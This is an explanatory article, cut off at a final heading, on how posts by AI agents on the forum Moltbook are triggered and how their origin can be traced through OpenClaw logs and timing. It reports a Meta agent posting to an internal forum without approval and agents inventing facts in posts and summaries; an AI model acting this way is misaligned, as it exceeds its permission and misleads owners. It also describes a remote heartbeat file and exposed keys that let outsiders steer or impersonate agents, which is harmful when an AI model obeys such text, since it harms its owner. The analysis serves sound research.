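# Who starts an AI agent's forum post: standing instructions, owner prompts or the agent's own choice

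## How an assistant agent comes to post on a forum

Moltbook is an internet forum whose members are AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. He modelled its threads, votes and topic communities ("submolts") on Reddit's, and set a rule that people may read but not post. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a large language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025 and renamed it twice in the week Moltbook opened, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, so all three names appear in older files.

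Some of the posts made the news within days. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, covered them for the Associated Press under a headline in which agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, added apparent consciousness to these claims and argued that people had overwhelmingly driven the stories. To judge such a claim about a particular post, a reader has to know what started the agent and what text was in the model's context at the time.

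### The agent and its files

A language model produces text only when a program sends it text. An assistant agent is a model plus software that keeps memory files for it, gives it tools (running commands, fetching web pages, sending messages) and lets it act between its owner's messages. The owner is the person who sets the agent up, pays for it and can message it. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously in the background, often on the owner's own computer, and links chat apps such as Telegram or Signal to a model such as Claude or GPT. The model is inactive until something triggers the gateway to start a run. The gateway then assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, carries out any tool calls the model returns, and continues until the model has finished.

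What carries over from one run to the next is mostly text in files. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the default sheet of operating instructions for a new agent, has the line "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity". The ones that matter most here, going by OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and an earlier list in OpenClaw's documentation, are these:

- AGENTS.md holds rules and priorities. OpenClaw loads it at the start of every session.
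- SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and also loads every session.
- MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. It loads only in the main, private session with the owner, and a separate daily log records recent events.
- HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for periodic wake-ups.
- Skill files explain how to use a particular service. Moltbook is one such service.

Owners write some of the text in these files and OpenClaw supplies templates for the rest, but the agent can also edit them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the research group's account of the agents it runs, describes them installing tools and documenting what they learn. An owner can also ask an agent in chat to rewrite its HEARTBEAT.md. A line in one of these files may therefore have come from the owner, a template, a website or the agent itself in an earlier run, and the line alone doesn't show which.

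### What can start a run

An OpenClaw agent does nothing between runs, so every post it makes has a trigger, the event that started the run. The most familiar trigger is a chat message from the owner. In a group chat, a message from someone else can also start a run, for instance if it mentions the agent by name.

The heartbeat is a run that the gateway starts at a set interval, without a message from anyone, by sending the model a standard prompt. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), in a copy from 7 January, three weeks before Moltbook opened, gives a default interval of 30 minutes. The prompt then included instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md, to "Consider outstanding tasks" and to check on the model's human now and then during the day. A later version of OpenClaw's documentation keeps the 30 minutes (an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models). Its prompt has stricter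 instructions, which are to follow the file strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The gateway normally drops that answer, so the owner sees no message from that run.

The gateway delivers the heartbeat prompt as a user message, just as it delivers the owner's own messages. By default, the heartbeat runs in the main session, which is the agent's ongoing conversation with the owner. Something the owner said in the afternoon can still be in the model's context during an evening heartbeat, and the agent can then post about it on Moltbook even if nobody mentioned the site in that conversation. Owners can instead choose a fresh session for each heartbeat, mainly to save money, because this cuts the text the model has to read from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000.

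In the same later version, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat when HEARTBEAT.md exists but contains only blank lines, headings or comments. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do, which is about as much freedom as the default set-up gives it. Heartbeats don't always run every 30 minutes, because the gateway delays them while other work is in progress and an owner can restrict them to certain hours. The owner can also trigger one at any time with a typed command and attach a line of text to it, so a heartbeat run may include a new request from the owner.

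Scheduled jobs, or cron jobs, are for exact times and one-off reminders. An appendix to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on OpenClaw agents, distinguishes them from heartbeats by noting that a cron job can run in an isolated session, away from the main conversation, and can use a different model. In practice people mix the two, so a cron job can start a run that follows the heartbeat checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran agents on Moltbook for a week, using a scheduled job to send each agent a short directive every 20 minutes. The agent then read its HEARTBEAT.md and worked through a seven-step routine. Each agent ran roughly 400 sessions, some of which the researchers restarted by hand after server trouble or rate limits.

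The remaining triggers are outside events. OpenClaw's current overview, *Automation*, lists webhooks (requests from another service), incoming email, and hooks, which are scripts that react to events such as a restart. It also describes standing orders, which are permanent instructions usually kept in AGENTS.md. Standing orders don't start anything themselves, but OpenClaw includes them in every session. The heartbeat now uses the same scheduler as an owner's timed jobs, and HEARTBEAT.md is no longer listed as a standard file. The studies of Moltbook from early 2026 cover the older design.

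Under Moltbook's standard instructions, a reply waits as a notification until the agent next checks the site, rather than waking the agent.

### From the invitation to a post

The owner normally starts the process of creating a Moltbook account. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, recorded the steps shown on the home page on 30 January. The owner sends the agent a one-line message asking it to read Moltbook's skill file and follow its instructions. The agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the owner then posts a tweet to prove ownership.

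ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a copy of an early skill file in a public directory of OpenClaw skills, describes how an agent joins the forum. The agent runs a few commands that download the forum's files into its skills folder. It registers by sending Moltbook a name and a short description, and gets back an API key (in effect a password for programs), the claim link and a verification code. It passes the link to its owner, and the account becomes active once the owner has tweeted. A later version of the skill file adds an email check before the tweet.

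Next the agent adds lines from the skill file to its own HEARTBEAT.md. Under these instructions, if four hours or more have passed since its last Moltbook check, the agent should fetch the forum's heartbeat file, follow it and record the time in memory. This workspace file is only a short reminder. The routine itself is in a similarly named file, heartbeat.md, on Moltbook's server, and the agent downloads it again on each visit. Whoever controls the server can therefore change what many agents do without touching their machines. Willison worried that the site's owner or an intruder could use this control against users, and ClawHub's security scan flagged the skill as suspicious partly because of the same risk.

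Suppose a heartbeat fires at six in the evening. The gateway sends its prompt, and the agent reads HEARTBEAT.md and compares the stored time of its last visit with the clock. If the last visit was at four, it skips Moltbook and goes on to the next item. If the last visit was at noon, it fetches the forum's routine and reads the feed. It may then vote, comment or post. To post, it sends the forum a request containing the community, a title, the text and its key. After the visit, it updates the stored time and the run ends. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, describes the same loop, with a "maybe" before both the comment and the post. The routine brings the agent to the forum, but the model's output on each visit determines whether it posts and what about.

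The early skill file limited agents to one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day. Under the file's instructions, an agent did not need to wait for a heartbeat if its owner asked for something on Moltbook, such as "Post about what we did today". A post is only a web request with a valid key, so a person or a simple script that has the key can send one without an agent.

### Four hours or thirty minutes

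Accounts differ on how often agents visit Moltbook, partly because two settings determine it. OpenClaw's heartbeat sets how often the agent wakes, and the Moltbook instructions pasted into HEARTBEAT.md set how often a wake-up includes a visit. With both at their January settings, an agent woke up to 48 times a day and visited Moltbook at most six times. Accounts also differ because Moltbook changed its instructions.

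| Date | Source | What it sets | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2026 | OpenClaw, documentation | Wake-up | 30 minutes |
| 30 January 2026 | Willison, quoting the skill file | Moltbook visit | 4 hours or more |
| Undated, early version | ClawHub, copy of the skill file | Moltbook visit | 4 hours or more |
| February 2026 | *Agents of Chaos* | Wake-up | 30 minutes, or 1 hour with some Anthropic logins |
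| Undated, February 2026 or later | Moltbook, later skill file | Moltbook visit | 30 minutes |
| 16 April 2026 | Zerhoudi and colleagues, quoting the skill file | Moltbook visit | 30 minutes |

The interval in the skill file changed from four hours to 30 minutes after 30 January and before mid-April, probably by 9 March, when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. The later file is undated but can't be older than February, because it includes a test that Moltbook introduced that month. Schlicht was telling reporters as early as 30 January that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes, although the skill file still had the four-hour interval that day. He may have meant the heartbeat.

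We can therefore assume a four-hour interval for posts from the forum's first days. The interval is harder to determine for later posts, because an agent that joined in January kept the old lines in its own HEARTBEAT.md until it or its owner edited the file, even if the skill file on the server had changed. Agents on both schedules were probably posting during the same period for some time.

### Moltbook from its launch to late 2026

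Two days after Moltbook launched, its home page listed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. On 31 January journalists reported an exposed database that let anyone take over an agent's account, and Moltbook went offline for a few days while its operators fixed the flaw and reset every agent's key. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February. A week later, posts reached 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. They attribute both swings to changes in the forum's instructions. They also attribute a halving of daily posts after 1 March to another such change, a redesign of the heartbeat routine.

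In February Moltbook also introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep humans out. When an agent submits a post, the forum holds it back and returns an arithmetic problem hidden in garbled text. In one unscrambled example from Moltbook's later skill file, a lobster swims at twenty meters and slows by five, and the right answer is 15.00. The agent has five minutes to reply. A language model reads such text easily and a person typing by hand is slower, but a person can also have a script pass the puzzle to a model. Passing the test is therefore some evidence that a model was involved, but no evidence about who wanted the post.

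Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and took its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 6 June the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, and owners had verified 206,839 of them, about 7%. Registration takes one request to the server and no proof of identity, so the larger figure is a poor guide to the number of working agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that posted at least once in the forum's first 40 days. By summer 2026 the forum's posters included simple bots that are not agents, and Moltbook was still running under Meta late that year.

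## What counts as instructed, prompted or self-initiated

Someone who asks whether an agent posted by itself may want to know what activated the agent, what told it to post, or what determined the subject and wording. The answers often differ. For example, a heartbeat may send an agent to Moltbook, but the model picks a subject that isn't in its instructions. The table gives the answers for four imaginary posts.

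| Post | What woke the agent | What told it to post | What fixed the subject and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check-in | Heartbeat | Moltbook's routine | A suggestion in Moltbook's instructions, which the model put into words |
| Dictated advertisement | Owner's message | The same message | The owner |
| Essay written during a heartbeat | Heartbeat | Moltbook's routine, which left posting optional | The model, drawing on the feed and the agent's files |
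| Post made during an unrelated task | Owner's message about the task | Nothing | The model, drawing on the task |

In a study of Moltbook's first twelve days, the philosopher Holly Lewis quotes one of the forum's suggestions for a check-in, "share something you helped your human with today" (Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*). A run log published by ChatBotKit, a service for building AI agents, contains a real parallel to the essay. During a Moltbook heartbeat, the agent noted that one author's introspective posts dominated the feed. It then planned its own post on how agents' personalities drift, because that subject was getting attention.

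A case at Meta nearly fits the last row. An engineer asked an agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had put on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, as The Information reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to The Verge's account in the AI Incident Database. But because the task was about a forum question, the model may have misread the request as including a reply.

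A post's label depends on what led the agent to post. A standing instruction is a lasting order in a file or schedule that leads to posts without a new message from the owner. An owner nudge is a chat message from the owner that leads to a post, whether or not it specifies the subject. A post is self-initiated if it resulted from neither. The essay in the table therefore comes from a standing instruction, even though the model found the subject.

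Li used "autonomous" differently, applying it to accounts that post at regular intervals, because regular posting suggests that no person is stepping in. But these posts are among the most clearly instructed on the forum when classified by what triggered them.

An owner can also instruct an agent to be spontaneous. One of the rule files in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* gave the agent "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook and contained the instruction "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent". An agent that posts under those rules is following a standing instruction, although the file leaves the topic open. According to an October 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the owner has to switch on proactive heartbeat behaviour. An unrequested post during a default heartbeat would therefore now be better evidence of self-initiation than one made under the looser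 January prompt.

### S1nth and the open request

Owners' requests vary a lot in how much of the post they specify. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a range from "Post about whatever you want" to a finished text that the agent only has to copy. The agent S1nth seems to have received a request near the open end of this range.

Lewis quotes a post that S1nth made on 29 January, the day after Moltbook opened, titled "I've Been Alive for 4 Hours and I Already Have Opinions". S1nth wrote that it had named itself at about two that afternoon, and that its owner had "philosophied me into existence" and then told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. The rest of the post is mostly jokes about the forum.

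If the story is true, this post was an owner nudge, because the owner's message woke the agent and told it to post that day. The message didn't set the subject, and most of the content didn't come from the owner. The jokes came from what S1nth had read on Moltbook, though the post also quotes the motto from the owner's X profile ("Cogito, ergo es") and refers to his conversation with the agent that afternoon.

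The only evidence for the owner's message is S1nth's own text, and agents make things up. Lewis warns that S1nth's count of the comments on another agent's thread may be exaggerated. The message also explains only one post. S1nth posted again on 2 February, about the Ship of Theseus (the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is the same ship), and the passage Lewis quotes doesn't show what led to that post.

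### Removing one input

A counterfactual test makes these judgements more exact. The test is whether the post would still appear if one input to the run were removed and the rest kept. S1nth would probably not have posted when it did without its owner's message, but it would probably have posted without the motto on his profile, though the post would have had one fewer joke.

The answer depends on what counts as the same post. Without the owner's message, S1nth might still have posted within a day, because its joining instructions could have led it to post at a later heartbeat, but it would not have made this post that afternoon. Anyone running the test has to decide beforehand whether to look for any post within some period, a post on the same subject, or a post with much the same wording.

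Language models also give different outputs from the same input, so the result is a probability. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for tracing an agent's failures to particular steps, deals with this by running the agent forward many times after each change and comparing the outcomes. Applied to a forum post, the calculation is:

Effect of an input = P(post with every input present) − P(post with that input removed)

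Suppose an agent posts in 8 of 10 runs with the heartbeat and all its instructions in place. It never posts without the heartbeat, or without the Moltbook lines in HEARTBEAT.md. Without the passage in SOUL.md that tells it to be sociable, it posts in 4 of 10. Removing each of the three separately therefore lowers the posting rate by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. These effects add up to 2.0, more than the original rate of 0.8, because the heartbeat and the Moltbook lines are each necessary, so each gets full credit for the same posts.

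Epidemiologists have long had the same problem. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, gives the example of heart disease caused by smoking, inactivity and poor diet together. Each such case counts towards all three causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. For the same reason, "80% owner" does not mean that the agent's share is 20%.

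The effects can also add up to too little. If an owner asks for a post just as a scheduled job triggers the same one, the agent still writes it when only the request or only the job is removed, so both score zero. The tester has to remove both at once to catch this.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing agent runs, describes Shapley values as a way to detect such overlaps and combinations. A Shapley value is the average difference an input makes over every order in which the inputs could be added, and the values add up to the total effect. They are less useful for deciding who started a post. With two inputs, each gets half the credit whether both were necessary or either would have been enough, even though the post depended on the owner only in the first case.

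### Real causes and real effects

In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026), Alexander proposes asking whether an agent's post has real causes and real effects. Many readers of Moltbook wanted to know whether the agents meant what they posted, but Alexander sets that question aside because people may never settle whether an AI "really" cares about anything.

An agent might complain that its owner is making it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site. To look for real causes, Alexander would ask whether the agent is actually working on such a site, and whether it complains more often when the code is full of bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. A real effect would be a change in its later behavior, such as a tendency to avoid crypto if the owner tells it the next day to make money and offers a choice between another crypto site and a drop-shipping business. Similarly, if a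 religion founded on Moltbook forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, one can check whether its members stop calling tools in their ordinary work.

When the forum was four days old, Alexander's own verdict was "not too real yet". Agents had founded religions and political movements but dropped most of them. He expected this to change as models became able to work on longer tasks.

Whether a post has real causes doesn't show whether it was self-initiated, because an owner can order a truthful post about the day's work and an agent can post an invented story unasked. Alexander was nearly fooled by an agent that thanked another for a new workflow and claimed that it "used to spend weeks debating" software design, which he pointed out it could not have done. Another agent, called Emma, told a story about its owner from the year before. Alexander doubted it because OpenClaw was so new, but he then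 found a Reddit post from eight months earlier that confirmed the story and gave the assistant's name as Emma. He still couldn't tell how the agent knew the story or whether its owner had suggested the post.

### Configuration and discretion

Some sources attribute every post to the agent's owner. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai, who told MIT Technology Review that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Renstrom (2026), writing for the radio station WBUR, argues that AI writes the posts but does not do so autonomously, since people register the agents and direct them to subjects. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, concludes that the owner determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up.

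This view is strongest where an owner's choice has lasting effects. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed several owners, one of whom had first given his agent a narrow focus on food affordability. When its replies became repetitive, he widened the focus to finance. He may not have asked for any particular finance post after that, but the agent would probably have written far fewer of them without the change.

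However, "explicit" is too strong. *When Agents Talk* itself acknowledges that some owners leave their agents a lot of latitude, and S1nth's owner apparently gave no subject at all. The argument from set-up also applies equally to every post an assistant agent makes. Neither a dictated advertisement nor an unrequested post would exist without the owner's configuration, so the argument can't be used to distinguish them.

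Responsibility for a post is a separate matter from who started it. Days after Meta bought Moltbook, the forum changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* notes that this includes omissions. Under those terms, owners are responsible even for posts they never wanted.

The opposing view is that an agent following a routine can still make choices. Lewis points out that an agent with instructions to check Moltbook can decide not to post. The ChatBotKit agent's routine left it room to choose what to write about, much as a columnist with a weekly deadline does. Alexander takes a middle position. He would find the posts interesting if most owners told their agents to go on Moltbook and have a good time, but an agent that starts a religion because its owner told it to is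 only carrying out an order. He searched Twitter for owners' prompts and found four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral", which leaves the subject open but pushes the agent towards the kind of post that makes news.

An agent's discretion over its subject is real but easy to overrate, because a model run twice on the same prompt may produce two different subjects by chance. The subject is more plausibly a choice if it depends on something particular to the agent, such as its memory files, and if the agent returns to similar subjects when the feed changes. Even then, someone else arranged the visit, so the best candidates for self-initiated posts on Moltbook are those made outside the routine visits.

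### What to look for

Outsiders usually see only the public post. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that this can never settle a single post's origin, because for anything an agent posts unasked, an owner could have privately instructed it to post the same text in the same community at the same time. The argument holds if outsiders can't read the agent's configuration, but it shows only that both origins are possible, not that they are equally likely.

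They allow one partial exception. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the post is more likely to be autonomous, while a slow response proves nothing. But a standing instruction to comment on breaking news would produce the same fast response, so speed rules out only a new prompt from the owner.

Li is more optimistic and holds that the right signals can make attribution feasible. The two positions conflict less than they seem, because Li looks for patterns over many posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that groups of agents can differ measurably even when single posts can't be classified.

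The table lists the evidence to expect for each origin. Showing that a post was self-initiated mostly means showing that nobody requested it, which requires a more complete record than showing that it was instructed or prompted.

| Origin | Session log | Timing | Text | Replay with one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Usually a heartbeat or scheduled job as trigger; a lasting order to visit or post in the model's context | Often regular gaps (a low coefficient of variation), including while the owner sleeps | Often close to themes in the agent's files or the forum's suggestions | Post usually disappears without the standing order and survives without recent owner messages |
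| Owner nudge | An owner's message that leads to the post, usually as the trigger | Often irregular, during the owner's waking hours | May repeat the message; an open request may leave no trace | Post usually disappears without the message and survives without the forum routine |
| Self-initiated | Any trigger; no request to post anywhere in the model's context | No pattern of its own; follows whatever started the run | Often about the task in hand or the agent's notes, but can resemble either of the others | Post still appears in some runs after removal of every possible request at once |

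## Logs and platform records

A session log is the most direct evidence of what led an agent to post. It records what started the run and much of the text the model read, but it is stored on the owner's machine, where forum readers can't see it. In early 2026 they could read Moltbook's public pages and, for a short time, an unprotected database.

### What OpenClaw records

OpenClaw saves each session as a transcript, adding new entries without rewriting old ones. The entries include the owner's messages, the model's replies and tool calls, and the results of those calls. OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)*, from February 2026, describes transcripts as JSONL files (plain text with one entry per line), but OpenClaw now keeps them in a database file for each agent.

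Every OpenClaw session has a key that shows where its messages come from. According to OpenClaw's *Session keys, ids, and transcript events*, the key for the agent's main chat ends in "main", a scheduled job's key starts with "cron" and a webhook's starts with "hook". A post from a session whose key starts with "cron" therefore came from a scheduled job.

The session key doesn't distinguish a heartbeat from an owner's message, because both normally run in the main session and enter the transcript as user messages. Current versions of OpenClaw mark the heartbeat with the words "OpenClaw heartbeat poll" and use other markers for a scheduled wake-up or a finished background command. In a log without these markers, a reader can look for the standard wording of the heartbeat prompt.

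The transcript leaves out some of the model's input, including files such as SOUL.md that enter through the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a separate record, on by default, that stores the system prompt, the available tools and each tool call. OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes an audit ledger that lists which agent ran, when, and which tools it used, but never the text of a prompt or message.

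OpenClaw keeps these records for very different periods. The limits below are the defaults as of December 2026, and most come from its *Store maintenance and retention*.

| Record | Contents | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of an ordinary chat | Messages, tool calls and results | Moves to an archive after 30 days without activity |
| Transcript of an isolated scheduled job | The same, for one run | 24 hours in the live store |
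| History of scheduled runs | Which jobs ran and how they ended | 7 days |
| Trajectory capture | System prompt, tools, compiled prompt, tool calls | 14 days, and the latest 10 MiB per session |
| Audit ledger | Runs and tool use, without text | 30 days |

These limits make an owner's request easier to find than a scheduled job. Someone who searches the logs a week later may find a remark about Moltbook in the owner's chat from the afternoon of the post, but not the transcript of the isolated job that made the post. The warning in the audit ledger's guide that "Absence of a row proves nothing" applies to all of these records.

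For posts from January and February 2026, the transcript is the record most likely to survive. Any trajectory capture from those months is long past the 14-day limit, and current versions of OpenClaw no longer read capture files from before July.

### Tracing a post through a log

The first record to check is the tool call that published the post. Its wording and time should match the public post. If the post was published after Moltbook introduced its arithmetic test in February, the log should also contain the puzzle and the agent's answer.

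The reader then goes back to the event that started the run and checks everything between that event and the post. By default, OpenClaw adds any message that arrives during a run to that run. So if an owner writes "tell Moltbook about this" during a heartbeat, the owner prompted the post, even though the heartbeat started the run.

The slowest part is listing every instruction the model had read before it posted. Instructions can come from the system prompt, HEARTBEAT.md, the routine on Moltbook's server, memory notes, earlier chat messages or other agents' posts. For each one, the reader has to check whether it called for a post and who wrote it. Suppose a heartbeat on Wednesday leads to a post about the owner's garden, and the agent's memory file contains the note "share the garden project when it's finished". The agent may have come up with that idea itself, or it may have written down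 a request the owner made on Monday. The reader would need Monday's log to find out, because Wednesday's doesn't show where the note came from.

The transcript can also differ from what the model read. To save space, OpenClaw drops old tool results from the prompt but leaves them in the transcript, so the transcript may contain an instruction that was no longer in the prompt when the model posted. In a long session, OpenClaw replaces older conversation with a summary. The original messages stay on disk, but the model works from the summary, which can change a request. If the owner wrote "maybe post about this one day" and the summary has "user wants a Moltbook post", the model gets a firmer instruction than the owner gave.

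Extensions to OpenClaw can add messages that the model reads but the chat window hides, so scrolling through the chat isn't enough. A trajectory capture solves most of these problems because it includes the prompt as OpenClaw compiled it. However, the separate system-prompt file in an exported capture contains the latest version, which may include changes made to SOUL.md after the post.

### A scheduled visit on ChatBotKit

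ChatBotKit has published the log of another scheduled visit to Moltbook, by an agent that runs on ChatBotKit's own service instead of OpenClaw. The first message is an instruction to fetch the current trigger's details and carry out the instructions enclosed with it. The routine is to read Moltbook's latest instructions, then use command-line tools to take part in the community. The second step includes voting and "write new post / observations".

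The agent loaded version 1.12.0 of Moltbook's skill file and read the feed. It tried to upvote five posts, but Moltbook returned a 403 error (access forbidden) because the owner hadn't finished setting up the account. The agent then tried to publish a post whose title began "the algorithm knows I refreshed the feed 47 times today", but Moltbook blocked that too.

This attempted post fairly clearly came from a standing instruction. A trigger started the run, and the routine called for a new post, with no owner's message in between. The routine didn't set a subject. The subject probably came from the feed, since the agent's summary of it mentions several posts about self-analysis and one about agents performing vulnerability for attention, and the agent jokes about the same habits in its draft. The number 47 looks invented, because the log of this run shows far fewer readings of the feed.

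The public version of the log names the tool calls but omits their commands, and asterisks cover two of the agent's remarks. The owner's copy should not have these gaps. Readers of the public version have to rely on the agent's closing summary for the post's title and for the claim that the agent tried to publish it.

The agent also saved its draft in a file, "ready to fire the moment the account is unlocked". If a later run had published the draft, the log of that run would have contained the finished text but no record of how the agent wrote it. The owner's account set-up would have let the post through, although it wasn't a request to post anything.

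### What outsiders could see

A visitor to Moltbook could see a post's text, timestamp and votes, the account's name and the owner's linked X account, but none of these shows what prompted the post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, written when the forum was less than a week old, concluded that for individual posts "it can be impossible to tell" whether a bot wrote the text or a person heavily influenced it.

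The public pages could at least show whether a post existed. Platformer reported that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake, including one in which an agent appeared to reveal its owner's credit card details.

Moltbook's operators knew little more than visitors did about what triggered a post. The web request that delivers a post doesn't identify what started the agent's run. The security company Wiz published a sample agent record from the forum's database, with fields for the agent's name, ID, credentials, karma (its vote score) and followers. Even a complete set of these records would not show which posts an owner had asked for.

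### The exposed database

*Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz's researchers got that record with a database key they found within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary users. The key was in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, the company that hosts the database, designs such keys to be public, but they are safe only if the site's operator also sets rules for which rows a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and write the whole database.

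Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently found the same security hole, and 404 Media reported it on 31 January. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media confirmed the exposure itself and demonstrated a takeover with O'Reilly's permission.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC that evening, and Moltbook had closed the last security hole by 01:00. Its first fixes stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but not from changing posts. Wiz proved this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a disclosure notice.

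The database listed about 1.5 million agents and roughly 17,000 human owners, or about 88 per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) quoted. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that the number of registered agents was close to meaningless, because a simple loop could create millions of accounts.

Most of those accounts can't have posted, because Platformer put the total at a little over 124,000 posts when Moltbook was claiming 1.5 million agents. Even if no account had posted twice, only about one in twelve had posted. Agents also registered before owners claimed them, so many accounts may never have had an owner, and the average of 88 doesn't describe a typical user. The number of people behind the active accounts could be lower than 17,000, because one person can own several X accounts. A count of owners also doesn't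 measure how many posts they asked for, since someone with 88 agents on heartbeats might never message any of them about Moltbook.

The exposed keys matter more for judging individual posts. Each agent's record included the key that authorises its posts, so a stranger could copy it and publish under that agent's name. Owners could already do this by using their own agents' keys in a script. In all the cases below, the public page would look the same, but an intact session log would often show the difference.

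| How the text got onto Moltbook | What the owner's session log would contain |
|---|---|
| The agent posts during a heartbeat | A heartbeat prompt, then the call that publishes the post |
| The owner dictates the post to the agent | The owner's message with the text, then the call |
| The owner or a script uses the key directly | No such call |
| A stranger uses the exposed key | No such call |
| A stranger edits the post in the database | A call with different text |

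A post under an agent's name therefore didn't prove that the agent had written it. This applies most strongly to posts from before 1 February, including many that made Moltbook famous. Wiz showed that forgery was easy but didn't estimate how often it happened. The flaw is a reason to doubt posts that have no other evidence behind them, though it is weak evidence that any particular post is fake.

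Votes from those days are just as doubtful. In Wiz's sample record, an agent called KingMolt has 502,223 karma points and 18 followers.

### The verdict of "fundamentally ambiguous"

The Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies manipulation on social media, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. Li reports that it concluded the distinction between human-written and AI-generated content was "fundamentally ambiguous", and that people could influence the posts through several channels that the site's design couldn't block. Li objects that the Institute treated the difficulty of making this distinction as a final answer, and proposes using the timing of an account's posts instead.

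I think the Institute is right that the origin of a single post is ambiguous when judged from the public page alone. But "fundamentally" is too strong, because the ambiguity comes from where the records are. An owner with an intact log could often settle the matter in a few minutes.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show who started a post, because it only tests whether an AI wrote the words.

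### What account checks establish

Moltbook uses a claim tweet and an email check to link an agent to whoever controls an X account and an email address. Its arithmetic test indicates that software is posting.

None of these checks identifies what prompted a post. In the ChatBotKit run, every vote and post failed because the owner had not completed verification. If the account had been set up, Moltbook would have accepted either the scheduled post or one the owner had dictated word for word.

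Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* shows how easily an owner can dictate an agent's posts. The owner can tell an OpenClaw agent to publish an exact text, which it will do immediately, or schedule such posts at regular intervals. The researchers set up several Moltbook accounts and ran them from one place, with orders such as "Use account #5 to publish post X in submolt Y". One of their posts received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from their own accounts. Two accounts can therefore both pass the checks and still be controlled by the same operator.

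### How far to trust a log

Owners decide whether anyone else sees their logs. Only the owner can export a trajectory capture, and OpenClaw describes the exports as meant for support and debugging, not public posting, because they can contain private messages. An owner can also turn the capture off. OpenClaw holds incognito sessions only in memory, so requests made in them disappear when the gateway restarts.

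An owner who publishes a log could have changed it first. OpenClaw only adds to a transcript, but the transcript is a file on the owner's computer, which the owner can edit with other software. peleke, a developer who wrote a security analysis of an OpenClaw set-up, rated the risk of someone altering or deleting logs as high because the files had "no tamper evidence". Copies outside the owner's control can help verify the log. A chat app such as Telegram may still have the owner's messages, and Moltbook has the time of the post. For a complete record, OpenClaw recommends an external logging system.

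A partial log can mislead as much as a forged one and is easier to produce. An owner could publish the real log of a heartbeat run that ended in a dramatic post but omit the previous day's chat, in which they had asked for something dramatic. To support a claim that nobody requested the post, the owner would also have to publish the earlier sessions and the history of the agent's files.

Even a complete log may not identify the person who sent a message. OpenClaw doesn't record who started a run unless the owner turns that feature on, and a run started with a shared password or access token isn't linked to a named person.

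Logs also contain the model's own explanations, which are weaker evidence than the trigger or the instructions. In its closing summary, the ChatBotKit agent wrote that it had "Crafted an original post". This describes the text fairly, but someone who read only the summary could miss that the routine had ordered a post. If an owner asks an agent the next day why it posted, the model writes a new answer from its current context, which may no longer include the instruction that led to the post. A reason given before posting is somewhat better evidence because the model can't have invented it to answer a later question, but the agent might have posted even if that reason had not applied.

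## Timing patterns: regular intervals as a sign of scheduled posting

Session logs stay on owners' machines, but every post on Moltbook has a public timestamp, so anyone can check whether an account's posts appear to follow a schedule. Li built a test on this idea that several later studies have used. The 12 February 2026 version of Li's study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts, from the forum's launch to 10 February.

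### From the heartbeat to the coefficient of variation

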